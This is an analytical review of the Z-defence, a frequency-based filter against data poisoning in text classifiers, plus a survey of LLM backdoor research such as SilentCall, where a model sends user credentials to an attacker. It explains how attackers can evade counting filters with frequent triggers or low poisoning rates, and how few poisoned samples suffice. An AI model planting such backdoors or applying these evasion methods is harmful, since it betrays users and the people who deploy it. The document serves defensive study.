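The relative cut-off also limits the length of the shortlist. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/18², or 1 in 324, of any set of numbers can lie 18 or more standard deviations from the mean, so a list of 15,000 scores can have at most 46 such outliers. In principle, an attacker could evade the filter by planting more than 46 equally strong trigger words, because their scores would raise s until none of them reached the cut-off. BadNet uses only five trigger strings, far too few to have this effect.

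He and colleagues do not specify whether m and s cover all labels together or each label separately, which could matter for the four labels of AG News. They also do not mention a minimum count for features. Including thousands of words that occur once would pull s towards 1 and so lower the cut-off for everything else. Anyone reproducing the filter exactly would need to check the team's released code for these details.

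### How sensitive is the filter to the cut-off?

The team chose the cut-off of 18 standard deviations after looking at where the extreme outliers lay in preliminary experiments. They then varied it, using words as features and the Syntactic attack on SST-2 and QNLI. As the cut-off rose, the FRR (clean examples removed) fell and the FAR (poisoned examples missed) rose. Both levelled off above 18, and the team reports the same trend on OLID and AG News.

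One would expect a level stretch if there is a gap between the scores of the suspicious words and the rest, since any cut-off inside the gap gives the same shortlist and deletes the same examples. The stretch has to end because a cut-off above the highest score would leave all the poison in place.

He and colleagues count this stability as an advantage over competing defences, which need a poisoned dataset to tune their thresholds. The advantage depends on whether 18 suits other data. They chose it by looking at datasets they had poisoned themselves, and the sweep covers only one attack, in which no particular word is the trigger. In *SEEP* (2024), they reuse the threshold for the Z-defence and remark that FAR and FRR can help calibrate it. A defender with a suspect dataset cannot compute either rate, because doing so requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

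### Why word pairs miss a scattered trigger

He and colleagues compared the four kinds of feature by filtering the data with each, training a BERT model on the remainder and measuring the attack success rate. The table gives these rates in percent, and lower is better.

| Feature | SST-2: BadNet | SST-2: InsertSent | SST-2: Syntactic | QNLI: BadNet | QNLI: InsertSent | QNLI: Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
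| Words | 9.4 | 3.0 | 37.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 19.6 |
| Word pairs | 100.0 | 3.5 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 94.1 |
| Ancestor paths | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.2 |
| Root-to-leaf paths | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 87.5 |

Although word pairs contain more information than single words, they fail completely against BadNet, the crudest attack, because BadNet inserts its strings at random places. The string "tq" therefore has a different neighbour in almost every review, as in "affair tq" and "often tq", and the 6,100 reviews that contain it are spread over thousands of different pairs. If one word in twenty is "the", the pair "the tq" occurs in about 300 of these reviews and scores about 14, compared with 64 for "tq" alone. A pair with a rarer neighbour might occur in three reviews and score 1.4. Since s is at least about 1, the cut-off is at least about 18, so even "the tq"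 falls short of it. Even if the filter had shortlisted that pair, it would have deleted only a twentieth of the reviews containing "tq".

InsertSent avoids this problem because its trigger always stays in one piece. The pair "watched this" appears in all 13,470 poisoned reviews, wherever the attacker inserts "I watched this movie". The pair scores about 95 by the same formula, and word pairs work nearly as well as single words against this attack. Word pairs hardly help against the Syntactic attack. Its paraphrases often open with "when" or "if", but different words follow ("when it", "when he", "if you"), which again splits the count among several pairs.

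Ancestor paths also fail against BadNet, probably for a similar reason. The parser infers a part of speech for "tq" from the surrounding words, so the string does not always produce the same path. Against InsertSent on SST-2, filtering with ancestor paths removes 99.5% of the poison but still fails, apparently because the roughly 67 poisoned reviews that remain are enough for the model to learn a fixed sentence as the trigger.

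A root-to-leaf path is an ancestor path with the word added at the end, as in ROOT → NP → ADJP → RB → very. Adding the word changed the success rate by at most 1.1 points. He and colleagues found no tangible difference between the two kinds of path and kept the shorter ancestor path.

### Three filters, and the order of the third

The Z-defence comes in three versions. Z-TOKEN applies the steps to single words, and Z-TREE applies them to ancestor paths. Z-SEQ, the default in most of the 2023 experiments, runs Z-TREE first, then counts the words in the remaining examples and runs Z-TOKEN on those.

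The order matters because each filter deletes evidence that the other uses. Suppose a path occurs in 13,300 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, and half of the examples have the target label. The path scores about 111. If Z-TOKEN runs first and removes 98.8% of the poison, only 160 poisoned examples are left, and the path's score falls to 4.7, well within the range of ordinary features. Z-TREE then doesn't detect the path, and the result is no better than Z-TOKEN alone.

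He and colleagues give this explanation for what they saw on SST-2 under the Syntactic attack, where Z-TREE misses 0.5% of the poison and Z-TOKEN 1.2%. The gap looks small, but it is the difference between about 67 and 162 poisoned reviews. They tested both orders, along with a union that scores words and paths on the full dataset and deletes an example if either filter flags it. These are the results for the Syntactic attack, in percent:

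| Combination | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy | QNLI: ASR | QNLI: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-TREE, then Z-TOKEN | 29.7 | 92.1 | 19.1 | 90.1 |
| Z-TOKEN, then Z-TREE | 35.7 | 91.4 | 19.8 | 90.2 |
| Union | 19.8 | 91.6 | 21.3 | 88.8 |

On SST-2, running Z-TREE first lowers the ASR by six points, well beyond the run-to-run variation of up to 1.5 points reported in the main experiments. Running Z-TOKEN first gives an ASR of 35.7%, close to the 37.3% from Z-TOKEN alone, as the explanation predicts. On QNLI, the order makes no real difference. For BadNet and InsertSent, the two orders are within half a point of each other on both datasets because Z-TOKEN catches nearly all of that poison in either position.

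Only one of the six comparisons shows a clear difference, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and He and colleagues also write that they saw no significant difference between the orders. There is still a reason to run Z-TREE first. When it works badly, as it does with BadNet, it leaves plenty of poisoned examples, so the trigger words still stand out when Z-TOKEN counts them.

The union avoids losing evidence because each filter runs on data that still contains all the poison. On SST-2 it lowers the ASR to 19.8%, not far from the 16.9% of a model trained on clean data. On QNLI it does slightly worse than applying the filters in either order and lowers clean accuracy by more than a point, perhaps because it discards more clean examples.

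The names can be confusing in later work. *SEEP*, by He and colleagues, lists a single "Z-defense" among its competitors. The detection figures for Z-defense match those of Z-TOKEN in the 2023 paper on SST-2, OLID and QNLI, but match those of Z-TREE for the Syntactic attack on AG News. *SEEP* therefore mostly compares against the word filter, without the tree step that the 2023 paper recommends.

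### What the filter does without, and what parsing costs

Z-TOKEN needs no trained model and no clean reference data. It counts words in a single pass through the data, and the filtered dataset can then be used to train any model. It also outputs a short list of words with their labels, which a person can check before deleting anything.

Z-TREE, and therefore Z-SEQ, is less simple because it needs a constituency tree for every training text. He and colleagues produced the trees with Stanza, a free language-processing toolkit. Its parser is itself a trained model, although it was not trained on the suspect data. For AG News, the defender has to parse 108,000 news items, many of which contain more than one sentence. He and colleagues give no parsing times, so it is unclear how long this takes compared with training a BERT model.

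The defender only has to parse the data once, because the trees do not change with the cut-off or the order of the filters. The filter needs a parser for the language of the data, and it depends on that parser's quality. The texts in these experiments include tweets, reviews with random letter strings and clumsy machine paraphrases, all of which are harder to parse than edited prose.

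## How much poison does the filter catch, and how much clean data does it discard?

He and colleagues tested the Z-defence by poisoning a fifth of the training examples in each of the four datasets, running the filters, and fine-tuning BERT-base on what remained. They trained each model for three passes over the data and averaged the results of three runs. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 points for the attack success rate (ASR) and 0.5 points for clean accuracy (CACC), so smaller differences mean little. BadNet's letter strings and InsertSent's fixed sentence should be the easiest triggers to find by counting.

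### Poisoned examples missed and clean examples lost

The table shows the percentage of clean examples that each filter wrongly removed (FRR) and the percentage of poisoned examples that it missed (FAR). The last column shows the percentage of the training set that remained after Z-SEQ.

| Dataset | Attack | Z-TOKEN FRR | Z-TREE FRR | Z-SEQ FRR | Z-TOKEN FAR | Z-TREE FAR | Z-SEQ FAR | Kept by Z-SEQ |
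|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 0.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 66.5 |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 24.6 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 64.9 |
| OLID | BadNet | 0.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| OLID | InsertSent | 3.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| AG News | BadNet | 3.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 5.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 74.1 |
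| QNLI | BadNet | 0.0 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 49.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| QNLI | InsertSent | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 80.8 |

Z-TOKEN, the word filter, missed almost no poisoned examples in any of the eight cases. On SST-2, a FAR that rounds to 0.0% means at most six of about 13,470 poisoned reviews stayed in the data.

Z-TREE, which uses only the grammar of each text, misses at least half of the BadNet poison on every dataset except QNLI, where it misses 49.4%. Against these two attacks, the tree step in Z-SEQ removes more clean data without catching more poison. On AG News under BadNet, Z-SEQ deletes 37.6% of the clean items and Z-TOKEN alone deletes 3.6%, while both miss 0.0% of the poison. He and colleagues explain that there are few distinct ancestor paths and that clean and poisoned texts share them. They still made Z-SEQ their default because the tree step helps against the Syntactic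 attack on AG News, and a defender does not know which attack to expect.

*SEEP*, a later paper by the same group, reports that the Z-defence misses 1.47% of the BadNet poison on AG News. That is roughly 180 to 320 news items, depending on how many the team actually poisoned. The model trained on the filtered data, including these items, had an ASR of only 0.6%, about the same as a clean model. By contrast, about 67 leftover InsertSent reviews were enough for a working backdoor on SST-2. A low FAR therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor survives, and a defender also needs to know what the remaining poisoned examples look like.

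### Why the attack success rate does not fall to zero

Without a defence, both attacks succeeded almost every time. After Z-SEQ, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to about the benign ASR, which is the rate for a model trained on clean data. The table includes two measurements of the benign ASR, one from the 2023 paper and one from *SEEP*. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, Z-SEQ | Floor (2023) | Floor (2024) | CACC, no defence | CACC, Z-SEQ |
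|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 100.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 100.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| OLID | BadNet | 99.9 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| OLID | InsertSent | 100.0 | 37.1 | 38.5 | 34.2 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| AG News | BadNet | 99.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 99.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
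| QNLI | BadNet | 100.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| QNLI | InsertSent | 100.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 91.0 | 91.1 |

After filtering, the ASR is never more than one point above the 2023 floor. Ordinary classification errors account for part of that floor, but the trigger can also influence the predictions of a model that has never seen poisoned data. On the same SST-2 reviews, the floor is 9.0% with BadNet's strings and 2.9% with "I watched this movie", perhaps because stray letters make a review look slightly less favourable.

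On OLID, the ASR stays near a third even though the filter removes essentially all the poison. The target label there is Not Offensive, so an attack counts as successful whenever the model misses an offensive tweet, which clean models often do. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri et al., 2019), which introduced OLID, reports that its best baseline, a convolutional neural network, recognised only 63% of the offensive test tweets. Such a model would have an ASR of about 37% even if the trigger had no effect.

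BERT does better, but not by much. OLID was the dataset for a public competition with 104 entries for this task. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winner used BERT-base and had a macro-F1 score of 0.829. Macro-F1 averages a score for each label, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The third-placed team also used BERT, and *UM-IU@LING at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) reports that the model mistook offensive tweets for harmless ones more often than the reverse. The team suggested that the model might favour the majority label (two thirds of the tweets in the original training set are not offensive).

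The OLID floor is also imprecise, because the test set has only about 240 offensive tweets. The 2023 floor of 38.5% for InsertSent and the 2024 floor of 34.2% differ by about ten tweets. The filtered model's score of 37.1% is below the 2023 floor by only three or four tweets, which is too small a difference to show that filtering produces a better model than clean training.

### How much of the training set remains

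Z-SEQ kept between 55.6% and 80.8% of each training set. It should keep at most about 80%, because the intended poisoning rate was 20%.

These retained shares do not fully agree with the FRRs. On OLID under InsertSent, the filter removed 29.1% of the clean tweets and all the poison, so it kept at most 70.9% of the data, yet the reported share is 72.7%. On AG News, the figures are consistent only if poison made up about 11% of the data instead of 20%. Under BadNet, for example, 62.4% of the clean items survived and 55.6% of the whole set remained, so clean items must have been 89% of the set. The AG News figures for InsertSent also imply about 11%, as do the retained counts for a different filter in *SEEP* and the OLID figures for BadNet. The SST-2 figures for BadNet match 20%. He and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The retained shares are probably good enough as a rough guide to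 how much data the filter discards, but the poisoning rate may not have been 20% in every dataset.

### Why Z-TOKEN discards a quarter of the clean film reviews

Z-TOKEN discards a large share of the clean data only on SST-2 under InsertSent, where it removes 24.6% of the clean reviews. Under the same attack on the other three datasets, it removes 0.3% to 5.5% of the clean data. An obvious explanation is that film reviewers often use the words in the SST-2 trigger, "I watched this movie", whereas the trigger used on the other datasets, "no cross, no crown", contains less common words.

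Suppose "movie" occurs in 2,000 clean reviews, split evenly between the labels, and the poisoned set is 60% negative. After the attacker adds the word to 13,470 reviews labeled negative, its z-score for the negative label is about 85. Z-TOKEN would shortlist it and then delete every clean negative review that contains it.

The loss of clean data seems too large for the four words "I", "watched", "this" and "movie" to explain. The filter deletes about 13,250 clean reviews, and nearly all of these should be negative, because it deletes only examples with the label tied to the shortlisted word. The poisoned set is 60% negative and contains about 26,900 clean negative reviews, so at least one of the four words would have to occur in about half of them. That is hard to believe, especially since most texts in this version of SST-2 are short phrases cut from longer sentences.

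The attack also inserts a full stop. In the examples He and colleagues print, the poisoned review ends "journey . I watched this movie .", with spaces around the full stops, so a program that splits text at spaces would count a full stop as a word. Many SST-2 phrases have no full stop. If 26,000 clean reviews contained one, half under each label, the full stop would score about 29 for negative after poisoning. That would pass the cut-off of 18 standard deviations if the standard deviation of all the scores were 1.6 or less. The results for the other attacks fit this explanation. The filter discards no clean SST-2 reviews under BadNet, which adds no punctuation, but it discards 26.5% under the Syntactic attack, whose sentence template ends in a full stop.

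He et al. do not list the words that Z-TOKEN shortlisted, so it remains a conjecture that the full stop was among them. A defender could check this in minutes by reading the shortlist, and could remove the full stop from it before deleting any data. This would save clean data and still catch the poisoned reviews, because they all contain "watched" as well.

### Why accuracy barely moves

Despite these losses, CACC dropped by at most 0.8 points in the table, for QNLI under BadNet, and some models did slightly better after filtering. He and colleagues suggest that the small gains on OLID might come from removing spurious correlations, but these gains are within the variation between runs.

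Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than these datasets provide. In *Automatic Pruning of Fine-tuning Datasets for Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), RoBERTa-large reached 90.6% accuracy with 27% of the MultiNLI training data and 88.7% with 5.4%. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) describes subsets that preserve or even improve accuracy, since the discarded examples may include noise.

But those researchers chose which examples to keep, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy. When the 2024 study ranked the MultiNLI examples by a different score, one subset with 16% of the data gave an average accuracy of only 50%, with very large differences between runs. The Z-defence chooses examples by their words and grammar, regardless of how useful they are for learning the task.

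MultiNLI is also large, so 5.4% of it is still about 21,000 examples. Someone with 1,000 labelled texts who loses a third of them would probably notice the difference. The experiments do not cover datasets that small, because the four test datasets have between 11,916 and 108,000 training examples.

### What the losses could do to particular groups of text

Average accuracy can hide damage to some kinds of text, because the filter removes clean examples from only one label. Suppose 2,000 clean reviews contain "movie", half of them negative, and the filter shortlists "movie" for the negative label. It deletes the 1,000 negative reviews and keeps the 1,000 positive ones. Every remaining review that contains "movie" is then positive, so the filter has created a new correlation between the word and the positive label.

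This new correlation probably has only a weak effect on SST-2, perhaps because the reviews contain plenty of better evidence of sentiment. If models learned it strongly, adding "I watched this movie" to a positive review would make it look even more positive, and the ASR for InsertSent would fall below the floor of 2.9%, but it is 3.4%. He and colleagues do not report accuracy on negative reviews that contain the trigger's words, where any harm would appear.

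The danger is greater for a word that a small group of writers uses. On OLID, the filter deletes harmless tweets that contain a shortlisted word and keeps the offensive ones. If the word were the name of a religion or a dialect word, the model could learn to treat it as a sign of abuse. A defender can check for this by comparing how often each label occurs with words that matter to particular groups before and after filtering.

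Rare classes have little data to spare. Zampieri and colleagues also trained models to tell whether an insult was aimed at an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. The last class had only 395 training examples, and both of their neural networks scored zero on it, which they attributed to the small number of examples and the variety within the class. Deleting a quarter of such a class could only make it harder to learn.

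### When the data is clean to begin with

A defender usually doesn't know whether a dataset contains poison, so the filter must also be safe to run on data that nobody has attacked. He and colleagues ran Z-SEQ on the four clean datasets and measured CACC:

| Dataset | No filter | Z-SEQ |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| OLID | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 91.2 |

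Only the AG News drop of 0.7 points is larger than the usual variation between runs, and it is a modest loss for the protection gained. *SEEP* reports the same four accuracies for the Z-defence, so these do not appear to be a second measurement.

Neither paper gives the share of clean data that the filter removed in these runs. A dataset without a trigger may have no feature 18 standard deviations above the mean. In that case, the filter deletes nothing, and the experiment provides little evidence about how much filtering hurts accuracy. The small drop in accuracy would be more reassuring if the filter did delete a lot.

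### Common words as triggers

In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker should choose trigger words of medium frequency, such as "director" or "actors" in film reviews, because rare triggers like BadNet's strings stand out on a plot of label share against word frequency.

An attacker who chooses a common word as the trigger needs more poison. On IMDb, a set of long film reviews, Li and colleagues found that the minimum poisoning rate needed for an attack success rate above 90% rose roughly linearly with the word's frequency. For BERT, they estimated this minimum, in percent, as 0.15 + 0.092ρ, where ρ is the percentage of reviews that contain the word. A word in 10% of reviews therefore needs a poisoning rate of about 1.1%, and a word in half of them needs about 4.8%.

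He and colleagues tested Z-TOKEN against BadNet with low-, medium- and high-frequency trigger words. The results below are percentages. (The paper's own table has the headings for ASR and accuracy the wrong way round.)

| Trigger words | SST-2: ASR, no defence | SST-2: ASR, Z-TOKEN | SST-2: CACC, Z-TOKEN | QNLI: ASR, no defence | QNLI: ASR, Z-TOKEN | QNLI: CACC, Z-TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
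| Low frequency | 100.0 | 9.3 | 92.3 | 99.7 | 4.8 | 91.2 |
| Medium frequency | 100.0 | 6.2 | 92.1 | 99.7 | 7.6 | 91.2 |
| High frequency | 99.1 | 9.2 | 92.3 | 99.7 | 5.2 | 91.1 |

The filter works about equally well whether the trigger is a low-, medium- or high-frequency word. He et al. do not name the medium- and high-frequency words or report how many clean examples the filter removed, although a common trigger should increase that number the most. If the trigger occurs in 10% of clean texts, Z-TOKEN deletes about 10% of the clean examples with the target label.

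### What a 20% poisoning rate can show

The frequency test also depends on the poisoning rate, which He and colleagues appear to have left at 20%. In a set of 42,500 film reviews, half of them negative, a trigger word that occurs in 10% of the reviews scores about 46 for the target label if the attacker poisons 20% of the set. At 1%, close to the minimum that Li and colleagues estimate for such a word, it scores about 5.5, far below a cut-off of 18 standard deviations. Medium-frequency words are stealthy triggers because they work at low poisoning rates, and testing them at 20% removes that advantage.

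Real attackers have good reasons to poison less than 20% of the data. Li and colleagues expect a strong attack to poison fewer than 10% of the examples, because otherwise someone who reads a few random texts could discover it. At 20%, a person who reads ten random examples has an 89% chance of seeing at least one poisoned text. Attackers also gain little from such a high rate. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the rate from 0.5% to 10% for a clean-label attack that uses writing style as its trigger. The attack success rate was close to 100% on IMDb at 1% or 2%, and on SST-2 and a hate-speech dataset it began to level off above 5%.

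A high poisoning rate makes one part of the defender's job harder, because the same miss rate leaves more poisoned examples in the data. On SST-2, a filter that misses 1% of the poison leaves about 135 poisoned reviews at a 20% poisoning rate but only about 7 at a 1% rate. The 2023 results show that when a trigger word or fixed sentence occurs in thousands of examples with the target label, counting finds nearly all of them, and a model trained on the remaining data behaves like a clean one. The results are much weaker evidence about whether counting would detect a more careful attacker's trigger.

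## Does it still work when only a little of the data is poisoned?

Z-SEQ removed 92.8% of the poisoned news items in the Syntactic attack on AG News, but the backdoor still worked. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% without a defence and 99.5% after filtering. A model trained on clean data has an ASR of 4.1% on the same test set.

### What 7% of the poison amounts to

He and colleagues poisoned 20% of AG News, or 21,600 of its 108,000 items. Z-SEQ missed 7.2% of the poisoned items, or about 1,560, which made up about 2.3% of the 66,680 items it kept. He and colleagues conclude that poisoning 2% of a training set can be enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

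The exact share of poison left after filtering is uncertain. Z-SEQ also removed 32.1% of the clean items, which should have left about 60,200 items instead of the reported 66,680. Poison would make up 2.6% of those 60,200. The reported total fits better with a poisoning rate of only about 10%, which the AG News figures for the other attacks also suggest. At that rate, about 800 poisoned items remained, or 1.2%.

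In general, if ρ is the poisoning rate, the share of poison after filtering is:

ρ·FAR / (ρ·FAR + (1 − ρ)(1 − FRR))

A filter that discards a lot of clean data makes the poison it misses a larger share of what remains. If Z-SEQ had kept every clean item, the remaining poison would have been 1.8% of the data instead of 2.6%.

A filter fails if the poisoned examples it misses can still teach the model the trigger. DAN, a filter that uses a trained model's internal representations, missed only 1.1% of the same AG News poison, or about 240 items at the 20% rate, and the ASR fell to 5.8%. Somewhere between 240 and 1,560 leftover items, the attack went from nearly useless to nearly perfect. An easier trigger needs fewer leftover items. On SST-2 under InsertSent, a filter called Clustering removed 97.5% of the poison, but the ASR stayed at 100% with about 340 poisoned reviews left.

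### Tests at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%

He and colleagues also tested Z-TOKEN against the Syntactic attack at lower poisoning rates on SST-2 and QNLI. In the table below, the numbers of poisoned examples are calculated from the dataset sizes and the reported rates, and the other figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, Z-TOKEN | FRR | FAR | Poisoned examples | Left after filtering |
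|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 75.6 | 38.2 | 18.7 | 17.1 | 673 | 115 |
| SST-2 | 5 | 91.1 | 20.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3,367 | 24 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 93.4 | 23.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6,735 | 34 |
| SST-2 | 20 | 95.9 | 37.3 | 26.5 | 1.2 | 13,470 | 162 |
| QNLI | 1 | 87.1 | 4.4 | 20.6 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 4 |
| QNLI | 5 | 96.2 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5,000 | 35 |
| QNLI | 10 | 98.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 50 |
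| QNLI | 20 | 99.1 | 19.6 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 100 |

On QNLI, the false acceptance rate (FAR) hardly changes with the poisoning rate, but the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering rises with the number of poisoned examples left. With 4 left, the ASR is close to the floor of 3.9%, and with 100 left it is 19.6%. So the filter did better at low poisoning rates mainly because there were fewer poisoned examples to miss.

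The FRR and FAR for SST-2 at 5% and 10% are identical to QNLI's, which may be a copying error. Any error is more likely in the SST-2 rows, because QNLI's FARs appear again elsewhere in the paper. The ASRs differ between the two datasets and are probably right, but the counts of 24 and 34 leftover reviews may be wrong.

Z-TOKEN did worst on SST-2 when 1% of the training data was poisoned. It missed 17.1% of the poisoned reviews, removed nearly a fifth of the clean ones, and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 38.2%, against a floor of 16.9%. Low trigger-word counts probably explain part of this. As a made-up example, if "when" occurs in half of the poisoned reviews and in 800 clean ones, it scores about 63 for the negative label at a 20% poisoning rate. At 1%, it occurs in 337 poisoned reviews and scores about 11, which many ordinary words can also reach.

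By that reasoning, QNLI should also have been difficult at 1%, but Z-TOKEN caught 996 of the 1,000 poisoned examples. A word that occurred in all 1,000 and nowhere else would score only about 32, so the cut-off must have been lower than that. Either the standard deviation of the scores was under about 1.8, or the team did not apply the 18-standard-deviation rule in the same way at this poisoning rate. The filter also removed 20.6% of the clean QNLI examples, which suggests that the cut-off was low enough to shortlist a common word.

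He et al. report low-rate results only for the Syntactic attack. If 1% of SST-2 were poisoned, BadNet's trigger "tq" would occur in about 300 reviews and score about 19. That score would fall below the cut-off if the scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 or more.

### Clustering and DAN at the same rates

The alternatives, Clustering and DAN, did much worse when He and colleagues tested them on QNLI at the same four poisoning rates, again under the Syntactic attack. All figures are percentages.

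| Poisoning rate | FAR: Clustering | FAR: DAN | FAR: Z-TOKEN | ASR: no defence | ASR: Clustering | ASR: DAN | ASR: Z-TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3 | 71.8 | 0.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 0.7 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.5 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 19.6 |

At a 20% poisoning rate, DAN and Z-TOKEN look equally good. At 10%, Clustering still removes three quarters of the poisoned examples, but the 2,470 it misses are enough to keep the attack working, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls by less than a point. At lower rates, neither DAN nor Clustering helps much. A comparison at 20% alone would hide Z-TOKEN's main advantage, at least on this dataset, where the grammatical trigger is strongly correlated with individual words.

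### The same filtered data, a different model

He and colleagues also trained two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on data poisoned by the Syntactic attack and then filtered by Z-SEQ. RoBERTa is a later model with nearly the same architecture as BERT and more pre-training. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | SST-2: no defence | SST-2: Z-SEQ | QNLI: no defence | QNLI: Z-SEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
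| BERT-base | 95.9 | 29.7 | 99.1 | 19.1 |
| BERT-large | 95.0 | 30.6 | 99.2 | 15.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.8 | 34.7 | 100.0 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.7 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 51.7 |

On QNLI, Z-SEQ missed 0.5% of the poisoned examples, leaving about 100 among the 75,441 examples it kept (0.13%). These were enough to give the RoBERTa models an ASR of 52% to 60%. He et al. link the weaker protection to RoBERTa's greater capability, and the RoBERTa models are more accurate on clean QNLI inputs (91.6% and 93.2%, against 90.1% and 90.9% for BERT).

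Capability can't fully explain the differences in ASR, because on QNLI the larger model in each family has the lower ASR, and on SST-2 the families hardly differ. He and colleagues don't give a separate benign ASR for RoBERTa, so we don't know how much of its 52% to 60% ASR comes from ordinary errors, though the share is probably small, given the accuracy figures. Someone who cleans a dataset for others can't assume that an amount of leftover poison that is harmless to BERT will be harmless to another model.

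### A number of examples instead of a percentage

These results involve a few datasets of about 100,000 examples or fewer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each combination was run with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

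Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt, and counted a rise above 50 as clear degradation. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

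Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to text classification, because each training example pairs an input with a desired output. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. By an equation they fitted to these runs, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth, though they caution that other equations could fit the same points. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

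Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely between attacks. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired them with the one-word reply "Sure". With more than about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters answered triggered requests with "Sure" nearly every time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000.

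In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complicated behaviour. Their model uses software tools for the user, and when the system date reaches 2026 it also sends the user's credentials to the attacker. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common from about 1,000. ASR showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. However, the clean sets ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much narrower test of dataset size. Near the threshold, the result depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same data counts and almost the same training loss had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

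It is harder for a backdoor to survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned a pre-training corpus of 100 billion tokens, then put the models through full clean training as command-line assistants. They counted a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. For a 4-billion-parameter model and a rare trigger string, the ASR was 20.0% when 0.1% of the corpus was poison and 1.4% when 0.0005% was, which is 2,500 documents. Each result at a low poisoning rate comes from a single run. Because the corpus size was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. It does show that a few thousand poisoned documents don't guarantee a strong backdoor after later training. Hu and colleagues still conclude that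 a data filter would need to catch nearly all the poison, partly because the attack grew stronger with model size.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why poisoning a tiny share of the data can be enough, using a very simple classifier, a single artificial neuron. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a share π of one class. If the model can only reweight fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times stronger. If training can also shape a feature to fit the trigger, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times stronger.

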